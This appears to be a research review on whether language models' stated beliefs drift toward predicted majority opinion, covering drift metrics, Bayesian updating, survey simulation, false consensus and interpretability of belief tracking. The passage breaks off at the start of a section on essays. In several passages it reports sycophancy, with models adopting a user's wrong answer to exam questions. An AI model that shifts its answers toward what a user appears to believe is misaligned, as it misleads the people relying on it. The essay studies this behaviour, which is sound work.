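# Does simulating other people's beliefs make a language model's own stated beliefs drift toward conformity?

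## What conformity drift means and how it could be measured

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each token using probabilities it computes from the text so far. People use such models to answer questions about the world and to predict what other people think, such as how voters see a policy or what a reviewer will object to. Conformity drift is a possible side effect of asking for such predictions. It occurs when the model's own answers move toward the answer it predicts most others would give, or toward one it is shown most others giving, by more than they would have moved after a comparable but unrelated task.

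Conformity drift could arise when a user asks a model whether most people believe that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, the model replies that most do, and the user then asks whether the model itself believes it. The model computes its answer from its context, which is all the text it takes in. If the user had opened with the second question, the context would have contained only that question and any standing instructions from the developer. Now it also contains the model's own statement about what most people believe. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, are the same in both cases, but every token of the later answer depends on the whole context, so the earlier statement can influence it. Only experiments can show whether it does and whether the answers get worse.

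### What "belief" means for a model

Here, a model's "belief" means an answer it gives. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, define a stated belief as a response y to a question x about what the model believes, drawn from a distribution p(y | x). Adding context c changes the distribution to p(y | x, c), and the shift is the difference between the two. They warn that a stated belief may not match an internal one. An internal representation is information that researchers can read from a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text), whether or not the model ever states it. Researchers who record only text cannot tell whether the internal representation changed along with the answer. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, accept that limit by treating the probabilities a model reports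 as "behavioral commitments" and assuming nothing about the states behind them.

Stated answers would be of little interest if they varied haphazardly with the wording of the question. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. In each field they gave a range of models 500 cases and made 16 requests about them, such as for a probability, a decision or a bet. They fitted one hidden number per case, which they interpret as the degree of belief, and checked how well it predicted answers they had held back. For highly capable models, it put the held-back answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. It did much worse for weaker models. A probability stated outright was a fairly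 good measure of the hidden number, which is some reason to take a model's "70%" at face value.

Smolin and Wilder found that a model's answers change over the course of its own reasoning, so it can make sense to assign a belief to one running conversation and not to the model in general. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that models readily interpret the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If the model answers "yes" to the user's last question in the knuckle exchange, its stated belief may therefore have changed, or it may still be speaking for most people. An experimenter has to ask plainly for the model's own answer, and even then some doubt remains about whose belief it is.

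### Predicting others, speaking as another and hearing others

Other people's views can get into the context in several ways before a model answers for itself.

In prediction, someone asks the model what others think. The model's answer is the predicted consensus, which is what it expects most other people, or most other models, to say. A perspective-taking prompt, which tells the model to work out what another person thinks or to consider a question from that person's standpoint, involves much the same activity. Speaking as someone else goes further, because the model answers in the role of a persona, a character or identity that its instructions or training lead it to adopt.

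Hearing others means that messages from actual speakers, human or machine, enter the model's context. This happens in multi-agent debate, where several models exchange answers over rounds and may revise them. It also happens in an ordinary chat with an opinionated user, where a model that shifts its answer toward what the user appears to believe or want shows sycophancy. Only hearing adds someone else's judgment to the context. Much of the research on conformity in language models concerns hearing, and its results may not hold for peers the model only imagines.

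That research takes its vocabulary from social psychology. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, had groups of seven to nine students say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one worked for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they gave the same wrong answer. People judging such lines under ordinary circumstances err less than 1% of the time, but the 123 real subjects sided with the wrong majority in 36.8% of their choices, though about a quarter of them never did. Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and larger majorities added little. With one truthful ally, they erred a quarter as often. Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* distinguishes informational influence, which is accepting what others say as evidence about reality, from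 normative influence, which is conforming to what others expect. When Deutsch and Gerard put subjects behind partitions and had them answer by button, errors in the majority's direction fell from 7.08 per person to 5.92. Prizes for the most accurate groups raised them to 12.47. Even the anonymous subjects erred more than people who judged alone, and Deutsch and Gerard attribute the difference to informational influence.

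*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between informational and normative conformity to six language models. In the prompt, the researchers assigned each model a private preference (such as an apple to decorate a room), told it that its peers preferred a banana, and asked it to vote. Four models sided with their peers more often when the prompt described the vote as named rather than anonymous, although nothing about the fruit had changed. Five conformed more when told that their peers had already seen the room, which is an informational cue. Because the prompt supplied the preferences, the votes aren't stated beliefs in the sense above, but they show that wording alone can produce both kinds of conformity. A majority that the model only predicts fits neither category well, because no peers see its vote or report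 what they have observed.

### The drift formula

A test needs a set of questions with fixed options and, for each one, the majority answer that the model predicts. The experimenter collects those predictions in separate conversations, so that the yardstick is the same in every condition. The model then gives its own answer in three kinds of fresh conversation: directly, after predicting what most people would say, and after a control task that has similar length and format but nothing to do with the question. In each condition the experimenter counts the share of own answers that match the predicted majority. Then

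drift = (share after predicting − share when asked directly) − (share after control − share when asked directly)

Suppose the model matches the predicted majority on 40% of questions when asked directly, on 52% after predicting others and on 45% after the control task. Predicting others raised the share by 12 points and the control raised it by 5, so the drift is 7 points. The direct share cancels out of this calculation, but it is still useful because it shows how much any preceding task moves the answers. With 500 separate answers in each condition, the sampling error on such a difference is about 6 points either way, so a drift of 7 would only just exceed it.

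Without the control, the experimenter would have reported 12 points. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, points out that an answer can change just because the model is asked again, and so compared a debating peer's argument with neutral filler of the same length. An unrelated task may still be too weak a control, because reading about a topic can change a model's answers even when no one is pressuring it. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, six models changed between 6.7% and 27.2% of their stated positions after reading political texts. A stricter control would keep the topic but leave out the people, for instance by having the model list facts about joints before it answers the question about knuckles. A no-source condition, which states an answer in the prompt without naming a speaker, would show whether it matters that someone holds the view. Both Geng's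 and Qian's designs study text from outside the model, so neither fully tests drift.

Counting matches can also miss changes in how strongly a model holds an answer. A model whose confidence in an answer falls from 90% to 60% may still choose it every time. In Qian's debates, the probability of the option a model already held barely changed after a peer pushed back. Yet Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two models whose probabilities Qian could read, lowered its rating of its own earlier position from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. Recording stated probabilities or ratings alongside the choices would catch such changes. Qian describes them as responses to context, not lasting beliefs. The same caution applies to drift, because it does not carry over into a new conversation.

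### How far an answer should move

The drift score measures how far a model's stated beliefs move, but it doesn't separate mistaken movement from reasonable movement. A peer's opinion is evidence and deserves some weight. Atwell and colleagues allow for this when they measure sycophancy. They attribute the same opinion once to a third party and once to the user, and count only the extra shift toward the user. GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, moved 0.32 in log-odds when the opinion was a third party's and a further 0.08 when it was the user's. Llama 3.2 3B did not move toward the third party's opinion, but moved 0.62 when the opinion was the user's.

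Bayes' rule gives a benchmark for how much weight is right. Take a question with two options, and a model that puts 70% on A. A peer who is right 60% of the time says B. The peer would say B 40% of the time if A were true and 60% of the time if B were true, so the odds on A go from 70:30 to (70 × 0.4):(30 × 0.6), or 28:18. That is about 61%. Three such peers who err independently and all say B apply the same factor three times and bring A down to about 41%, at which point the model should switch. If the three are copies of one peer, the repetitions carry nothing that the first statement did not, and A stays at 61%. (All of this assumes that the peers' errors have nothing to do with whatever made the model favour A, which is doubtful when the peers are similar models.)

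Bara (2026) writes of copied reports in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that "another agent is not another observation". Copied and independent reports can look exactly alike. Starting from even odds, two agreeing reports that are each right 70% of the time justify 84.5% confidence if they are independent and 70% if one copies the other. Bara proves that no rule based only on the reports can be correct in both cases.

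Real model peers lie somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they share a developer or base architecture and when they are individually accurate. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how many independent reports a set of partly dependent ones is worth in a simple setting where the dependence is known. Three agreeing reports from one source, each 65% reliable, count as 3 independent reports when their errors are unrelated, as 1.7 when the errors correlate at 0.3, as 1.3 at 0.6, and as 1 when the reports are copies. The same calculation gives A a probability of about 54% for the peers in the example if their errors correlate at 0.3.

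| What happens after the model puts 70% on A | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|
| One peer says B | 61% |
| Three copies of that peer say B | 61% |
| Three peers with partly shared errors (correlation 0.3) say B | 54% |
| Three independent peers say B | 41% |
| The model only predicts that peers would say B | 70% |

Strong current models can do this arithmetic when the prompt states how the reports depend on one another. Shao and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source once in cases where every report was independent evidence. Both models complied in all 744 cases. They had been at the exact answer without the rule, and following it raised their squared distance from that answer by 0.044.

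Ordinary prompts do not include such parameters. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) measured how strongly a model's final answer still depends on its initial leaning once someone proposes another answer. Bayes' rule requires a weight of 1 on the initial log-odds, but on arithmetic problems nine models gave it between 0.20 and 0.65. With a weight of 0.4 and an otherwise correct update, the model in the example would drop from 70% to about 48% after hearing one peer, instead of the correct 61%. So a model with no pull toward agreement as such can still move too far after hearing a peer, possibly just because it gives its initial leaning too little weight.

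The last row of the table covers simulated others. When a model predicts that a peer would say B, the prediction comes from the same weights and the same question as the model's first answer. On the Bayesian account it is therefore not a new observation, and A should stay at 70%. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general form of this requirement, that nobody should be able to foresee from a rational reasoner's current belief which way the belief will move next. Further thought may move single answers up or down, but the expected change is zero. A steady movement toward the predicted majority would be foreseeable and would fail that test. *Martingale Score* tested for a different pattern, whether models' expressed beliefs move further in the direction they already lean, and found that they commonly do.

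The benchmark assumes that the first answer already used everything relevant in the model's weights, but a quick answer may not have. Bara notes that a model's parameters can hold information about the truth that is missing from the reports in front of it, so even an instruction to paraphrase may bring in some of that information. Predicting what others would say might do the same, by retrieving a fact or an objection that the direct answer missed. People seem to benefit similarly from making a second estimate that starts from a different premise, a finding that *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites as a precedent for varying the prompts given to teams of models.

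Drift is therefore not necessarily an error, and a test of it needs questions with known answers. A harmful revision changes a correct answer to a wrong one, and a beneficial revision does the reverse. The same 7 points of drift would raise accuracy on questions where the predicted majority is right and lower it where the majority is wrong. A test set of only popular misconceptions, like the one about knuckles, would make any drift look harmful.

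## Asking a model what other people think

When a user asks a model what most people think and then what it thinks itself, the model predicts other people's views and then gives its own with that prediction in its context. Researchers have studied the predictions in some detail but have barely studied the second answer, where any drift toward conformity would appear.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would ask both questions in both orders. In half of the conversations, the model would predict what most people say before giving its own answer. In the other half, it would give its own answer first, and those answers would serve as the direct answers in the drift formula. Comparing the predictions from the two halves would also show whether answering first changes the prediction.

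Searches of the literature turned up no experiment that does this. One may exist, but for now the evidence on simulated others is indirect.

*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) has the nearest design. It asked models pairs of questions in both orders, keeping the first answer in the conversation while asking the second, and ran a separate conversation for each possible first answer. It also swapped the letters that stood for the answers, so that a habit of picking "A" would not be mistaken for an opinion. Someone could adapt this design by making one question in each pair a prediction about what other people think. One conversation would then contain "most people would say yes", an otherwise identical one would contain "most people would say no", and the experimenter would check whether the model's own answer followed the prediction. This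 would separate the effect of the predicted answer from the effect of thinking about other people at all.

Two papers give some reason to expect the order of questions to matter. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked GPT-4o and a Claude model for the probabilities used in a Bayesian calculation. Both models' estimates changed substantially depending on whether they gave the likelihoods (how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis) before or after the other probabilities. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found more generally that a model's earlier answers shape its later ones. An order effect need not pull answers toward the majority, though. Whether it could depends partly on what the model's predictions of other people's beliefs look like.

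### How good the predictions are

A model predicts other people's views from what the prompt says about them and what it learned in training about people like them. Social scientists have measured both, because some want to use models as stand-ins for survey respondents. In this method, called silicon sampling, the researcher describes a person in the prompt and asks the model to answer as that person. Answering as someone else differs from estimating what share of people hold a view, but both depend on how the model represents other people.

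Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, built 5,441 such respondents from the demographics of a large American election survey and asked them ten of its questions. They compared simulated and real answers using a divergence that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.090 when the prompt gave the full description of each respondent and 0.265 when it gave none. Leaving out only ideology and party raised the score to 0.186. Those two attributes were also the only ones that did much to reproduce the differences between real subgroups, with age, race, gender and churchgoing adding little.

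*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports that models succeed at a second-order task, predicting what the public believes about other people's support for climate action.

Simulated samples are worse at reproducing disagreement within a group. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 two questions from the same election survey, on abortion and on unauthorized immigrants. They found severe homogenization, meaning that minority opinions appeared less often among the simulated members of a group than among the real ones.

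One possible cause is that the training text itself overrepresents some views. Li and colleagues favour another, which is that always giving the commonest answer pays. Suppose a share p of the population believes A and the rest believe B. A model that doesn't know which kind of person it is dealing with says A with probability q. Its chance of matching the person is

r = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

The slope of r with respect to q is 2p − 1, which is positive whenever A has a majority, so r is highest at q = 1. If 60% believe A, a model that says A 60% of the time matches 52% of people on average, while one that always says A matches 60%. Always giving the most popular answer is also best with more than two options, because the expected share of matches can't exceed that answer's share.

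The argument holds only for training that rewards matches. In pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, the score is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came. The expected score is then p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), and it peaks at q = p. Pretraining on representative text should therefore preserve a 60:40 split. Later training, which rewards answers that people approve of or that a grader marks correct, is closer to what Li and colleagues assume, and they present their account as a hypothesis. Users can also produce the effect themselves. A program that always takes the model's most probable answer turns 60:40 into 100:0, however good the underlying probabilities are. (Li and colleagues guarded against this by measuring the probabilities directly.)

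A model might still say "about 60%" when someone asks it what percentage of people say A, even if every respondent it simulates says A. Homogenization also doesn't change which answer is most popular, so a user who only asks which view is more common may get the right answer but a wrong impression of how one-sided opinion is.

The distortion can also favour the socially approved answer rather than the majority one. Chapala and colleagues scored how much further each model's simulated answers leaned toward the socially approved option than real people's did, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average lean was positive in all three models they tested (0.224 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.117 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.187 for GPT-4.1-mini). On a question about racial diversity, it reached 0.429 in GPT-4.1-mini. The approved option was also the more left-leaning one on every question with a clear direction, so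 the score may partly reflect political slant. Whatever the cause, a model can predict a consensus that is closer to the socially approved view than the real one is, and where only a minority holds the approved view, the model may get the majority view wrong.

### False consensus

People tend to overestimate how many others share their choices, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. A model with the same tendency would overestimate how many people agree with its own answer.

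Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, tested four models from early 2024 with stories from a 1977 study of the effect in people. In one story, a professor lets the class vote on whether students write term papers alone or in teams of three. The researchers told each model that it was an undergraduate with a given name, gender and nationality, and that it had made one of the two choices. They then asked what percentage of the general public would agree. They repeated this with 40 such characters for each choice in each story.

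Claude 3 Opus estimated that 60% of people would choose to work alone when the student had done so, and 40% when the student had chosen the team. People in the original study estimated 67.4% and 45.9%. The table gives this difference in percentage points for every story.

| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper: alone or in a team | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
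| Supermarket: sign or not | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Traffic ticket: pay or contest | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Space research: vote for or against | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 17.2 |

Each model showed a statistically significant effect in three of the four stories. The effect averaged roughly 8 to 14 points across the stories, compared with 19 for people. The significance tests deserve little weight because the 40 "respondents" were one model with the names changed, run at a setting that removes most randomness. The effect sizes are more informative, and they varied widely from story to story. Mixtral's estimate moved by 40 points in one story and by less than 1 in another.

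A gap of this kind is not necessarily a mistake. Someone who knows nothing about how others choose, and treats every possible split as equally likely, should count their own choice as a sample of one. That raises the share of people they expect to choose the same option from 50% to 67%. Someone who chose the other option should expect 33% to choose the first, a gap of 33 points. The gap should shrink as people learn how others choose. If both had seen 100 other people split evenly, their estimates would differ by about 1 point. A model trained on huge amounts of writing by and about people should be closer to this second case, so gaps of 20 or 40 points look too large.

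The larger difficulty is that Choi and colleagues wrote the choices into the prompt. They had wanted the models to choose freely, but the answers were too one-sided to analyse. Three of the four models had all 40 characters write the term paper alone, and the fourth had 37 do so. The main result therefore concerns the influence of a choice already in the context, though they report that the effect also appeared with free choices when a model's choices did split.

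A second round of their experiments supports that reading. Before asking for the estimate, the researchers added an argument against the student's choice. In the supermarket story, the gap reversed in all four models, from 25.5 to −29.5 points in Claude 3 Opus and from 40.5 to −33.0 in Mixtral. The estimates moved toward whichever side the latest text supported. An argument on an unrelated subject also raised GPT-4's gap from 8.3 to 19.5 points and Llama 2's from 1.0 to 37.0, so a test of drift needs a control task. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first reduced Claude's gap in the supermarket story to 6.6 points but left GPT-4's at about 8.

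### Two distortions, two kinds of drift

If a model treated its predictions of other people's beliefs as evidence, false consensus would strengthen its own answer, while an exaggerated opposing majority would weaken it. Suppose a model puts 70% on B when asked directly, in a population where 60% believe A, and treats its prediction as a poll of ten independent people, each right 60% of the time. (It should not, since a prediction from the same weights adds no new evidence.) An accurate prediction of six to four for A would lower its confidence in B to 51%, and an exaggerated prediction of nine to one would lower it to 8%. If false consensus led it to predict six to four for B instead, its confidence in B would rise to 84%.

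Exaggeration would strengthen drift, especially where real opinion is closely divided. False consensus would entrench the model's existing answer. This would barely affect the drift score, because if the model already agrees with its predicted majority, only its confidence can change. It would help for experiments to report how often the predicted majority matches the model's direct answer, and how the predictions compare with a real survey.

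The order of the questions may affect which distortion matters more. Choi and colleagues found false consensus when the context already contained a choice, as it would after the model had given its own answer. The simulated surveys overstated majorities when the context contained no earlier answer. If those patterns carry over, a model that predicts other people's answers before giving its own is more exposed to an exaggerated majority, while one that answers first is more likely to expect others to agree with it. Neither set of experiments rules out that a model's weights could tilt its predictions toward its own view even when that view isn't in the context.

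### Asking in the third person

Perspective-taking prompts usually swap "you" for "they", and that change alone can alter an answer. Chapala and colleagues made this kind of change to their survey questions. The original health-insurance question began "Do you favor an increase, decrease, or no change", and the reworded version asked how "this respondent" would assess the same options. Both versions used the same description of the respondent.

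This rewording alone brought simulated answers closer to real ones in two of the three models. The average distance from real people's answers on the social-approval scale, regardless of direction, fell by 0.064 from 0.314 in Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.043 from 0.198 in GPT-4.1-mini. It rose by 0.029 in Llama-3.1-70B, though the interval also included a decrease. That model's answers already tended toward the extremes, and a fuller rewording made them more extreme on some questions.

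Chapala and colleagues offer three explanations and cannot decide between them. The model may respond less as if it were being evaluated. It may be less sycophantic, because it is forecasting a third party's answer rather than giving a user its own opinion. Or it may stop playing a character and start predicting how a population would answer. Their other experiments count slightly against the first explanation. If it were right, a preamble promising respondents that nobody would judge their answers should have brought GPT-4.1-mini closer to real people, but it increased the distance by 0.065. They suggest that the promise itself may have drawn attention to being judged.

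None of the three explanations involves a change in what the model would say it believes. Under each, the model answers the third-person question differently because it is a different question, and a later "what do you think?" could produce the original answer again. Chapala and colleagues put every item in a fresh session and list question-order effects among the things they left out.

Grammatical person also affects how much weight a model gives to a stated opinion. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, most with around 7 billion parameters, multiple-choice exam questions along with a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. On average, the models chose that answer 63.7% of the time. The researchers then compared prompts in which the user said "I believe" with prompts that attributed the same belief to someone else, such as a computer science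 professor ("they believe"). First-person prompts produced more agreement with the wrong answer in every model, by 13.6% on average. The level of expertise claimed in the prompt made almost no difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, the internal computation for both kinds of prompt stayed close to that for the plain question through about the first 24 of its 32 layers. After that, the first-person prompt moved it much further away.

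This fits the sycophancy explanation, as does the earlier result by Atwell and colleagues, in which Llama 3.2 3B moved toward a user's opinion but not toward a third party's. But in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the prompt supplied the opinion, so the models didn't have to predict it. The experiment shows that models shift less toward a belief when it is attributed to someone other than the user, but not how far they shift toward a belief they have predicted themselves.

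*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compares perspectives more closely. It uses posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite objections and publicly mark the replies that changed their minds. The dataset has 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that changed the poster's mind and one reply to the same post that did not. Eight models judged each reply twice, once playing the poster and saying whether it had changed their own view, and once as an observer predicting whether it had changed the poster's.

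All eight models judged the author persuaded less often as observers than when playing the author. The shift was largest in Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Playing the author, it wrongly accepted a failed reply in 37.6% of all judgments and wrongly rejected a successful one in 8.0%. As an observer, the rates were 8.6% and 38.2%. Half the replies had succeeded, so these figures imply that it declared the author persuaded about 80% of the time when playing the author and 20% as an observer, though its total error rate was similar in both roles.

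Chen and colleagues connect the first-person result with sycophancy, because a model playing the author faces the argument directly and tends to give in. The observer's scepticism may have a simpler explanation. If most replies on such forums persuade nobody, "no" is a sensible guess for an observer who doesn't know the researchers balanced the sample. People show the opposite pattern, generally thinking others are easier to influence than they are themselves.

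The "I" in this experiment was a character, so neither condition recorded the model's own stated belief. Still, the results suggest that a perspective-taking prompt could have two effects. Thinking as an observer might make a model yield less to the user, but the model might then yield to the majority view it has predicted. An experiment that measured only agreement with the user would detect only the first effect.

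### Answering as itself and as a typical person

A model's own answers can drift toward the ones it gives for a typical person only if the two differ. On at least one subject, they differ a great deal for some models. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, gave 41 models questionnaire items about inner life, some of them about distress or loss of control, such as "my emotions get out of control". Each model answered as itself and again as a typical person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quarter of models least inclined to claim such states endorsed the distress items at 0.19 as themselves and at 0.47 as a simulated human. The most inclined quarter hardly changed, going from 0.54 to 0.58.

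Part of that gap comes from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Plisiecki and colleagues also tested 206 models with published weights, many of them both before and after this training. The versions without it already endorsed the items slightly more for a typical person than for themselves, by 0.09 on average. Size was almost unrelated to how readily these versions claimed such states for themselves, but among the trained versions, larger models claimed them less. Training seems to have taught the larger models not to say certain things about themselves that they still say about people.

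Earlier work by the same group relied on a related pattern, in which models differ from one another when they answer as themselves and converge when they simulate a human. Drift toward a predicted human consensus, if it occurs, would therefore tend to make different models' answers more alike. The questionnaire does not show whether this drift occurs, because each item was asked in a separate conversation. Questions about feelings are also a special case, because developers have reasons to make an assistant answer them differently from a person. The gap may be much smaller on ordinary matters of fact or policy.

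The results differ when the others are AI systems. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how they would behave in particular situations, such as whether they would switch to an answer a user suggested, and then asked the same about "a typical capable AI assistant". The wording affected the predictions. A model might state a policy of not switching when asked about itself, which counts as a prediction of 0 times in 100, but predict 100 for a typical assistant after reasoning about how such systems are trained. Yet a model's answers about itself did not match its own behaviour any more closely than its answers about a typical assistant did. When the models saw the specific situation, pooled answers from the other models predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answer did.

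Two answers can therefore look far apart but contain the same information. This makes drift harder to measure, because a model that has just estimated how often other people do something may keep estimating frequencies when asked about itself. Its answer might move from 0 in 100 to 60 in 100 because it has switched from stating a policy to making a forecast. Using fixed answer options with the same wording in every condition would reduce this problem.

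### How models keep a character's belief apart from the facts

A model's stated beliefs could also drift because it loses track of which views belong to whom. Two studies from 2026 examined the internals of models to find out how they keep these views separate.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with blue and "In fact the cup is" with red. To find where the difference arises, the researchers copied small parts of a model's internal state from one text into another and checked whether the answer changed. If copying a part from a text about a red cup changes the answer from blue to red, that part holds the colour.

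They found a part of the model that does hold the colour, which they call the value slot, but it holds it the same way for beliefs and facts. A slot identified from questions about Anna's belief controlled answers about reality almost as well, at 87 to 95% of its full effect in three model families. A separate part at the last token of the question, which they call a router, determines whether the model answers with the belief or the fact. The researchers copied the router's state from a text describing someone's belief about a different object of a different colour into a question that the model would have answered with the fact. The answer always switched to the colour Anna believed the object to be, never to the colour from the other text. The inserted state therefore changed which colour the model read out but did not supply the colour.

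A matching router selects the fact, and it is largely independent of the belief router. Removing each router showed that models use it in normal operation. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router cut correct answers about belief from 95.6% to zero, and removing the fact router cut correct answers about reality from 100% to 2.2%.

When the text doesn't state a belief and the model has to infer it, the inferred belief ends up in much the same slot as a stated one. For example, if Carol sees Anna paint the cup blue but doesn't see Ben paint it red, the model has to infer that Carol thinks it is blue. This is the closest these experiments come to predicting what someone thinks. Switching whom Carol saw changed the answer in about 99% of cases. Models with 7 billion parameters could make this inference reliably, but models with 3 billion could not.

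Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, asked whether this machinery is specific to reasoning about minds. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves. The owner then moves it to Juniper Lane, and the model has to say where Alice would go to find it. In a parallel story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the model has to say where the photograph shows it. A third version is a few lines of code in which one variable keeps an old copy of a list after the original changes.

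The researchers swapped the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) at a time and recorded how much the answer changed. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one group of heads in the middle-to-late layers detected whether a representation, such as a belief, a photograph or a list copied in code, no longer matched the current state of things. Heads in later layers then fetched the old or the current value. Largely the same heads detected the mismatch in all three tasks. The pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with the pattern for code and at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs. The researchers also extracted the "out of date" signal from the photograph stories and added it while the model answered questions about beliefs. This shifted the answers slightly more than adding the signal from the belief stories did. They caution that the model may also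 have machinery specific to beliefs that their method did not detect.

These results make it less likely that drift comes from models simply confusing someone's belief with the facts. Even fairly small models can hold two conflicting values and report the right one for each question. In Steele and colleagues' tests, models gave the fact instead of the character's belief at most 3% of the time. When weaker models failed on harder questions about what one character thinks another believes, their errors tended toward the facts. When the prompt named no one ("The cup is"), models gave the true colour at least 75% of the time. So these models default to the facts, even when the text attributes a different belief to someone.

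But "reality" in these experiments is a sentence in the prompt. When a model answers a question about cracking knuckles, the prompt doesn't contain the truth, so the model has to draw the answer from its weights. Neither study tested whether the routers protect that kind of answer. Questions of policy or taste may have no fact for a router to select. Sahin and colleagues' mechanism distinguishes an old value from a current one, which is different from distinguishing other people's opinions from the model's own. Neither study had the model write out what someone believes and then state its own belief in the same conversation.

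A model's answers can drift toward the majority without the model confusing other people's views with its own. It can represent that most people say yes, keep that separate from its own view, and still treat it as a reason to say yes. The models that Wang and colleagues tested may have correctly represented the opinion in the prompt as someone else's. If predictions do pull a model's own answers toward the majority, the cause could be a failure to keep the two views separate or a decision rule that gives the majority view too much weight. The experiments on routing are relevant only to the first.

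## How a model's own earlier words change its later answers

After a model predicts what other people think, its prediction stays in the context. Without a direct test of how much that prediction changes the model's next answer, the closest evidence comes from experiments on other text, including one-word answers, essays the model wrote to defend an assigned position, and long documents it read.

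### A single earlier answer

For *Written Once, Read Differently*, Marcus Armstrong wrote six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Each conversation contained one question, a Yes or No that Armstrong had inserted as the model's answer, and a second question about the same item. Pairing the questions in both orders gave 3,600 pairs, which Armstrong ran on 22 models with published weights, from 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. The Yes and No versions of each conversation differed only in that one token, so any difference in the second answer had to come from it.

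Armstrong measured the difference in log-odds. For a given question, let

ℓ = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

This is zero when the model is evenly split and grows as it leans toward yes. The coupling between a first question q₁ and a second question q₂ is

κ(q₁, q₂) = ℓ(q₂ | first answer Yes) − ℓ(q₂ | first answer No)

If a model says yes to the second question 73% of the time after a Yes to the first and 50% of the time after a No, the coupling is about 1. The same coupling would also take a model from 99% to 99.6%, which makes no practical difference. In about two-thirds of Armstrong's test pairs for models trained as assistants, the model already gave its second answer a probability of at least 99% when asked that question alone. Changing the first answer still moved the probability of a yes to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in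 the smallest Qwen3 model.

A positive coupling means that a first Yes makes a second Yes more likely. In that smallest Qwen3 model, every pair had positive coupling. But in 15 of the 19 models with assistant training, fewer than half of the pairs did, so a first Yes usually made a second Yes less likely. Some of this makes sense, because a model that has called a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable. Whether the coupling was positive or negative depended mainly on the second question, and hardly at all on how strongly the first answer registered in the model's activations.

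To find out how one word can do this, Armstrong recorded the activations at the answer token after a Yes and after a No for each question, and subtracted one from the other. The difference is a direction, a particular pattern of change in the activations. Pairs of questions with more similar directions tended to have more positive coupling, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.85 depending on the model. Averaging the directions over many questions gave one shared direction for each model. Armstrong then removed this direction by fixing the activations along it at their average value, through a range of layers, and leaving everything else unchanged. At most 17% of the coupling remained in any model, while removing a random direction left at least 75%.

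The shared direction records the earlier answer and seems to reflect some of a model's general tendency to say yes. In two small Qwen3 models, removing the direction also reversed more than a third of the answers to questions asked on their own.

The main prompt told the model that it was "a randomly selected adult" taking an opinion survey, so both answers belonged to the same character. A test of drift would have the model answer first as the survey respondent and then as itself. This change of role could matter a lot, because in one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, replacing the survey prompt with a helpful-assistant prompt raised the share of pairs with positive coupling from 12% to 81%. Armstrong also inserted the first answers, some of which the models might never have given. The experiment shows that one earlier word can change a later answer, but it gives no general rule for which way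 the answer will move.

### Essays for and against Putin

People who agree to write an essay that contradicts their own opinion often shift toward the essay's position. The shift is larger, or only appears, when they feel that they chose to write it. Psychologists usually explain this as a drive to keep actions and beliefs consistent. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried the procedure on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

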